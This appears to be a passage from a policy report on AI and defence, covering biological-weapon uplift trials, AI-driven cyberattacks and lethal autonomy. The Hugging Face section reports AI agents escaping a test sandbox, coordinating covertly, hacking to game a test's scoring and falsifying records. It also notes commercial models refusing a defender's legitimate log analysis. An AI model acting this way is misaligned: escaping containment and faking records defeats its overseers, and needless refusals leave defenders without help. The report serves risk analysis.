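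The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told the participants what to achieve, but not how.

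The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. In the one that involved growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

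Nine successes are too few to support a precise conclusion. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, and AI would have appeared to help.

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of participants would finish with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with AI. Far fewer did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Someone who had thought no effect and a doubling of the odds equally likely should still give the doubling about a 30 per cent chance after seeing the result.

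The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had helped as much as the researchers assumed when planning the trial, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, not four. According to one of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

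A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out, such as getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks together. But an attacker might also have a team, better AI and more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is an exercise that the AI company Reflection describes in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a rival's model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Reflection checked the plans against a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain, but nobody carried the plans out. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant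 outlier. Such a sample could easily miss real uplift, so the result is weak evidence of safety. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Why companies are more worried than the trial suggests

In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI rates a model High if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known threats. A higher rating, Critical, covers models that can help experts develop dangerous new threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the High threshold, and that it was applying the rating as a precaution.

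Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also distinguish known weapons from new ones. In 2026 they treated the threshold for helping with non-novel weapons as reached and the one for novel weapons as not reached. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a claim that does not cover novices working alone.

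AI models' scores on written tests are another reason for concern. One widely used test has 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. By spring 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

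Novices who took the test with AI's help scored 28 per cent, which is better than the virologists but well below what the latest models scored alone. The novices may have used weaker models, but they probably also missed much of the available help by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. A broader study of computer-based biology tasks, cited in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

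These results can all be correct, because they answer different questions.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of a model | Can the AI answer an expert's question? | Whether a novice would ask it, or could act on the answer |
| Computer-based test of novices | Can a novice get a correct answer with AI? | Laboratory work |
| Laboratory trial | Can a novice do the work with AI? | Newer models, expert users, obtaining materials |
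| Developer's threshold | Can the company rule out serious help? | How likely that help is to lead to an attack |

A scientist who runs a trial usually assumes that there is no effect until the data show one, whereas a company that applies a safety threshold as a precaution adds safeguards unless it can show that the danger is small. This precaution is reasonable when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. The baselines also differ, because OpenAI defines its High threshold relative to the tools people had in 2021, while the trial's control group had the internet of 2025.

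Companies may also have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

### Tacit knowledge

People who doubt that AI will produce many new attackers often point to tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so finding them was never the hard part. Her first example is moving small amounts of liquid with a pipette, which students sometimes attempt more than fifty times before succeeding. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly while supervised by someone with experience.

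The history of biological weapons strongly supports this argument. The Soviet Union ran the largest programme ever, employing tens of thousands of people in breach of the 1972 treaty that banned these weapons. It succeeded in making them, but in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written instructions weren't enough even there. When managers moved production to a new site, they also had to send experienced staff, and the work still took years.

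Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money, its own laboratories and trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with them. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed thirteen people with a chemical weapon. If a group with those resources failed with biological weapons, a lone novice with a chatbot seems much less threatening.

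But Aum's failures were not all due to a lack of manual skill. In one attack it sprayed a vaccine strain of a bacterium, which posed little danger. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed the problem, although the cult might still have been unable to get anything more dangerous. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, told TIME that many past attempts failed partly because the attackers lacked access to the right expertise. AI could supply at least some of that expertise.

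Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They say that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They note that about 7,500 students a year, including teenagers, compete to engineer biological systems. They also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. This claim is central to their argument, but outsiders can't safely check it.

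In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so perhaps people can pick up some tacit knowledge by watching videos.

The AI was surprisingly bad at a part of the work that needed no manual skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right components from a list before starting laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) finished the task. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components and the right method. If only those 29 had a real chance of finishing, the success rate for the laboratory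 work was 41 per cent.

Bad advice from AI was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect future trials to find more uplift. However, 17 of the 29 failed even with the right components and method, and people who chose correctly may have been better in the laboratory than those who didn't. Tacit knowledge is therefore still a barrier, but a lower one than the original result suggested.

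Automated laboratories could lower it further. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. In one task, the agents wrote code for a robot that moves liquids, which is the skill in Olvera's first example. The researchers ran one model's code on a real robot in three experiments, and it worked. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments in a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent.

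Someone still has to buy a robot, supply it with materials and notice when it breaks. An attacker could hire an automated laboratory instead, but its owner could then check the customer and the order. Automation may therefore replace the barrier of laboratory skill with one that depends on how carefully companies make these checks.

### Designing something new

The best-known evidence that AI can design viruses comes from work on bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not humans. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed them using AI models trained on genetic sequences. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked, according to *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026). Some killed the bacterium *E. coli* better than natural viruses do, which could be useful in medicine.

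It isn't clear how new these viruses were. The blog post *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the AI to a language model that has trained on many copies of one famous poem and writes something very similar when asked for a poem on the same subject. A close variation on a known virus is less impressive than an original design, but it could still evade defences that look for exact matches.

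Skilled scientists did the laboratory work, and about 95 per cent of the designs failed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI can help experts, but it provides almost no evidence about novices. Even experts would find it much harder to test a human disease than a virus that kills bacteria, because the obvious experiments would be unethical and likely to attract attention.

The models that do this work can be fairly small. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* contrasts them with general AI models, which need enormous amounts of computing power and data to improve. A government that monitored only the largest AI projects might miss a specialised biological model.

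### What a ministry should prepare

Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker can be identified and has something to lose. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI took nearly seven years to conclude that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, and he died before he could stand trial. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, says the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack. Better tracing could help deter states, but would do little to deter people who don't expect to survive or who believe nobody will find them.

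That leaves deterrence by denial. The Council on Strategic Risks, as summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, says Britain's 2023 biological security strategy implicitly takes this approach. Many denial measures are good hedges because they also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

| Measure | Known agent made by a novice | New agent designed by experts | Natural pandemic |
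|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Useful | Less useful, because screeners mostly look for known threats | No use |
| Disease surveillance | Useful | Useful if it can detect unfamiliar illnesses | Useful |
| Stockpiled vaccines | Useful if they match | Possibly useless | Useful if they match |
| Capacity to develop and make new vaccines quickly | Useful | Useful if a vaccine is possible | Useful |

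Disease surveillance is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If the number of cases doubles every five days, a health service that detects an outbreak twenty days sooner will find a sixteenth as many cases. It can start to respond before it knows whether the outbreak was deliberate. Surveillance is therefore worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone to make a weapon.

A ministry worried about newly designed agents should put more of its money into the ability to make new vaccines and less into stockpiles for known diseases. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments authorised the first fully tested vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

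Screening works earlier, when someone orders synthetic DNA. Suppliers can check whether the order resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. The rules, which also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They don't cover buyers who use private money, and most terrorists would presumably be in that group. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier.

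The funding organisation Sentinel Bio has set goals that a government could use to measure progress. By 2030, it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screened and each caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would still get through 28 per cent of the time, and one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would always get through. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless.

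National rules leave some gaps in screening because suppliers sell across borders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could lead foreign suppliers to screen too, because they will want access to the American market. AI may also make screening harder. Liu and colleagues found that agents beat the median expert on three tasks, one of which was evading screening. Screeners will therefore need regular testing against AI as well as people.

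Screening doesn't protect against natural pandemics, so it is a weaker hedge than surveillance or vaccines for someone who thinks a deliberate attack is extremely unlikely. It would still be worth having even without AI, provided it stays cheap and doesn't delay legitimate research. 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals.

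Health ministries control most of these measures, but defence plans depend on them. In the hypothetical border plan, reservists have thirty days to arrive, and planners assume they will be well enough to travel. An outbreak in the second week could leave a brigade short of drivers or medics even if the defence ministry made no mistakes. Yet the US government has recently scaled back some biodefence funding and left key posts empty, according to SFist.

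### What would settle the dispute

A larger laboratory trial with current models would help most in testing the claim about novices. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. They could use smaller groups if they gave participants more time, because more participants would probably finish. That trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little by defence standards. METR's post suggests running new trials every six months and describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money.

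A trial could also test the tacit-knowledge argument directly by giving a third group instructions that experts had checked. If that group did much better than the AI group, the quality of AI's advice would be the main barrier, and better models could remove it. If the third group did no better, the sceptics would have a strong case that practical skill matters more.

A large effect in the laboratory would not necessarily mean an equally large increase in risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future trial showing fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Learning the results of the 2025 trial and seeing one another's forecasts brought their estimates of biological risk noticeably closer together, so evidence seems to reduce at least some of their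 disagreement.

The claim about experts will be harder to test. Researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists, decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and avoid creating the danger they want to measure. They could use harmless organisms, but it would be unclear how well the results apply to dangerous ones. Governments may learn more from classified studies, which outsiders won't be able to check.

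Trials also take time, so their results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced. After a worrying result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Governments and companies would therefore do better to agree in advance on which results would make them act. For example, they could require stronger safeguards if novices with AI finished the trial's tasks at least 15 percentage points more often than novices without it, and have those safeguards ready before the trial begins.

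## AI and cyber weapons

Defence planners have assumed that a serious cyber attack, like a biological one, requires a skilled team, usually working for a government. Cutting off a country's electricity for long enough to matter in a war is much harder than breaking into a company with poor security. The attackers have to get into particular networks, learn how the machinery works, stay hidden until they are ready to attack, and cause damage that engineers can't quickly repair.

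The makers of the Stuxnet worm spent years on it and reportedly tested it on replica centrifuges. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after at least six months of preparation. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton estimated in 2017 that Stuxnet had very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She argued that the balance between attack and defence depends largely on each side's skill and organisation.

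States still carry out most of the attacks that worry governments. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports figures from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). His staff handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and they believe that about 75 per cent involved states.

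Suppose a government has fifty people who can carry out cyber operations, and each operation occupies five of them for months. The government can run ten operations at a time, so its enemy can guess the most likely targets and guard those first. If AI did nine tenths of the work, the same fifty people could run a hundred operations at a time, and guarding the ten most important networks would no longer be enough.

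### More attacks, faster and cheaper

In November 2025 Anthropic gave the first detailed account of a spying campaign run largely by AI. It said hackers working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into the systems of a few. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of decisions in each operation.

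Several security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records, and it explained little about why it blamed China. It also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its results, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its output. The campaign may well have happened as Anthropic described, but the only source for the 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic, which sells the model.

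Sources other than Anthropic now also report attacks that use AI. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that a group linked to China used an AI tool called Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. CrowdStrike's figure does not show how many of those organisations the group broke into. The FBI has warned that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, according to *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (ETV Bharat, 2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google thinks it has found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE) describes an earlier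 case in which a criminal who had already broken into one organisation used AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in November 2026. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, but none caused major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate could be much lower than four in five, because some of the victims came forward voluntarily and organisations are presumably more likely to notice attacks that succeed.

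Most of these attackers exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but it thinks the new elements are speed, persistence and low cost. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar conclusion about an attack by OpenAI's agents. So the assumption that attackers need scarce experts is already failing for ordinary break-ins. There is much less evidence of this for attacks that do lasting physical damage.

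### Simulated networks and real ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests how far AI models can get through a cyberattack without human help. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, ending in full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the multi-step test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The following month, AISI reported that a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

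Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45 per cent chance of finishing, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, so the improvement is probably real.

Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones. AISI gave the models access at the start, but a real attacker has to find a way in. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

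To see how much defenders might matter, take a model that finishes 60 per cent of the time and give the defenders a 10 per cent chance of stopping it at each step. Its chance of finishing becomes

0.6 × 0.9³² ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent. That would reassure the owner of any one network. But an attacker who tried a hundred such networks would have about an 88 per cent chance of taking over at least one. Human experts would need up to 2,000 hours for this, while an attacker with AI would mainly need to pay for computing. Cheap attacks therefore help criminals, who will accept any victim, more than they help a general who needs one particular port to stop working.

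AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long the tasks would take a person. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. However, only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and both models now complete nearly all of those. AISI is building harder tests that include active defenders.

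OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its own model, Astra. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it believed Astra was its first model to meet the threshold for Critical, its highest cyber rating. The rating applies to models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had said only that it couldn't rule this out for Astra.

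OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the judgement itself. Its definition assumes that the model has "the right tools and access", and access is often the hardest part of a military operation. But the rating obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, so the company had a reason not to give it lightly. The rating is also firmer than OpenAI's precautionary biological rating of 2025.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

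The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given equal effort. AI's effect on this balance in cyberspace is hard to predict because a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. The effect depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owner can fix it.

In a 2019 paper, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested that growing investment by both sides could favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding any one of them, independently. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average there are

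100 × p × (1 − p)

of these. The number rises until p reaches a half and then falls, because the defender eventually finds almost everything.

This assumes that owners install every repair before the attacker arrives. If they install only a share s of them in time, the average becomes 100 × p × (1 − sp).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if owners install every repair in time | Usable flaws if they install 60% in time |
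|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

In the model, very good AI leaves the attacker with almost no usable flaws if the defender repairs them promptly, but if repairs are slow, the attacker ends up with more than four times as many as at the start, and further improvements in AI barely reduce that number. The model is crude because it omits the tendency of two sides with the same AI to find the same flaws, which gives an advantage to whoever looks first.

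Defenders have sometimes found threats early. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker who had used AI to exploit a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Google discovered the plan and may have prevented a large attack.

Repair is the weaker part of the defence. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. After software makers fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, although Google found that most didn't work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that cost, limited organisational capacity and the difficulty of distributing a fix can delay or prevent its use. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but people who have run old computer systems will recognise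 these problems.

In 2025 the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that can't. Armed forces could be among those that can't. A bank may be able to install a software patch overnight, while a navy has to test it on equipment that may be thirty years old and then wait for the ship to return to port. If attackers can exploit a flaw three days after the patch comes out and the navy takes ninety days to install it, the ship is exposed for 87 days. Buying an AI that finds more flaws won't shorten that period, so a ministry that is slow to patch should probably spend any extra money on testing and installing patches faster.

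Several measurements would show which side is gaining.

| What to watch | Attackers are gaining if | Defenders are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unknown flaws that attackers exploit each month | The number stays near the 22 that Google counted in August 2026, or rises | It falls back towards the 2025 average of eight |
| Time to install repairs | Working attacks usually arrive first | Most owners install repairs first |
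| AISI's tests with active defenders | Models often finish | Defenders nearly always stop them |
| Serious attacks by criminals and small groups | They become common against infrastructure | States still account for most serious attacks, and the total falls |
| Failures of essential services | They last longer and hit several places at once | They get shorter even as attempts multiply |

Most of these figures can be misleading. The count of exploited flaws, for example, rises when attackers succeed more often, but also when defenders get better at detecting attacks. Failures of essential services are the most useful indicator for a defence ministry because they measure harm directly. In late 2026 attackers seem to be gaining against poorly maintained networks, but they have not yet used this to cause long or widespread failures.

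### Hugging Face and the missing culprit

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, suffered one of the best-documented attacks by AI agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company didn't know who was responsible and had reported the attack to the police.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gives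 the following dates in its technical report.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in the test reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
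| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. Agents began leaving each other notes in May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, but decided it didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity disabled a piece of internal software. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again.

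OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by sharing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Each company had a reason to tell the other the truth. Rival intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share such evidence with each other, because it would reveal what they were able to observe.

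Suppose the agents had escaped from a Chinese military laboratory and attacked American ports during a crisis over Taiwan. For a week after the attack, Chinese officials might have denied responsibility in the sincere but mistaken belief that China was not involved. If American investigators had meanwhile traced the attack to China, they would have taken the denial for a lie. A polite Chinese enquiry about the damage, like the one OpenAI made on 17 July, would have looked like mockery or spying. American leaders might have retaliated before anyone in Beijing knew that the attack had come from China.

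If a government loses control of its AI agents, promptly admitting it might not help much either. Suppose American leaders think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They expect a government that has lost control of its agents to admit it 90 per cent of the time, and a government that attacked on purpose to claim an accident 70 per cent of the time. Hearing the claim should raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

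The foreign government could offer the agents' records as proof. But METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI for much of the reading. OpenAI also chose the dates the team could investigate and could remove confidential material from its report. A government under attack would be unlikely to accept such terms from a rival.

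Motive can take even longer to establish. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. A mistake like this matters little between two companies, but a government that thinks an invasion will follow an attack on its ports may respond very differently. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had the same difficulty, because their advice depended on whom they blamed.

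Identifying who is behind a cyberattack is already difficult without runaway agents. In November 2026 hackers spoiled food at dozens of European supermarkets by tampering with the refrigerators. A former FBI official suspected Russia, others suspected Iran, and there was no clear evidence that the hackers had used AI. Google attributed the automated attack it discovered to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code, but named no group or state. Investigators also recognise hackers partly by their tools, which will be a weaker clue if criminals and several governments all use Artex. For now, the many traces that AI agents leave partly offset this.

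The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models, and OpenAI expects incidents like the one at Hugging Face to become more common. (California has sued OpenAI over the attack, and OpenAI rejects the allegations, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.)

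A ministry that runs its own AI agents should keep records of their actions where the agents can't alter them, and be able to search those records within hours. It should also choose its defensive AI before a crisis. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. But the commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on its own computers. Some defence ministries would not want to depend on such a model and would need to find an alternative before an attack.

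### Could a cyber attack disarm a country?

The wonder weapon that Mitre described to the Senate is a cyber attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. It would be far harder to carry out than breaking into many companies, because the attacker needs nearly everything to work on the same day.

AI would probably help attackers most with gaining access. Google found that one group linked to China had gained deep access to a network in as little as 15 minutes. But the most important military networks have no direct connection to the internet, and an attacker can lose access whenever the owner replaces a machine or installs a patch. Getting in early also gives the defender longer to find the intrusion, while an attacker that waits until the last day has to break into every target at once.

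The effects of cyber weapons are also hard to control. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Ukraine's forces kept fighting, but the attack cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

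The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one usually makes the others worse. AI might ease this trade-off by doing careful preparation quickly. But OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents that it had tried to isolate. An attacker who deliberately released a similar swarm might be unable to confine it to the chosen targets or stop it after the war.

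Backups are probably the hardest problem for the attacker. Suppose it needs to disable 30 ports, railways and military networks for a week. For each one, it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining access, an 80 per cent chance that the attack then works, and a 50 per cent chance that the owner can't restore service within the week. Each target therefore has a 36 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) of staying down, so on average about 11 of the 30 would, and the chance of disabling all 30 is practically zero. If AI raised the first two figures to 99 per cent, the average would rise only to about 15, because engineers could still restore service by switching to manual control.

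A flaw in widely used software could disable many systems at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. The failure was accidental, and most of the affected organisations recovered within days, but an attacker could try to cause a similar one and slow the recovery. Planners should therefore check whether their backup systems run the same software as their main systems.

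Even a very successful cyberattack would leave the victim with trained people and any tools it had stored offline or abroad. A disarming strike would become more likely if countries depended on a few datacentres to run the AI behind their cyber operations, because the attacker would have far fewer targets to hit. Keeping copies of the models on separate computers would remove much of that weakness. Nuclear command links are a special case, because losing them for even an hour could matter.

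An attacker may be able to undermine a defence plan by delaying troops, without disarming them. In the hypothetical border plan, suppose the reservists have 30 days to reach their positions and need 25. A cyber attack that stopped the trains for a week would make them two days late, even if the trains then ran normally. Spare lorries, manual signals and paper copies of the movement plan could recover those two days, and would also be useful after a flood.

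## Autonomous decisions to use lethal force

Defence planners assume that a person decides when to kill. AI can make this less true when weapons select and attack targets themselves, when software recommends targets to officers, and when leaders ask an AI system for advice in a crisis. People still make some decision in each case, but time pressure can turn it into a formality.

| Use of AI | What a person decides | How the decision can become nominal |
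|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets | Whether to activate it, where and for how long | Attacks come so fast that the crew leaves it switched on, or conditions change after launch |
| Software that recommends targets | Whether to approve each target | The officer has only seconds, or sees only the data the software used |
| Advice to leaders in a crisis | Which option to take | Leaders have minutes, and the AI has already narrowed the options |

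Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in 28 seconds, so the captain's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic beforehand.

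Large numbers of attackers create the same problem. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve six a minute. If sixty drones arrive in one minute, the officer must either let most of them through or leave the shooting to the software.

### What armed forces have used

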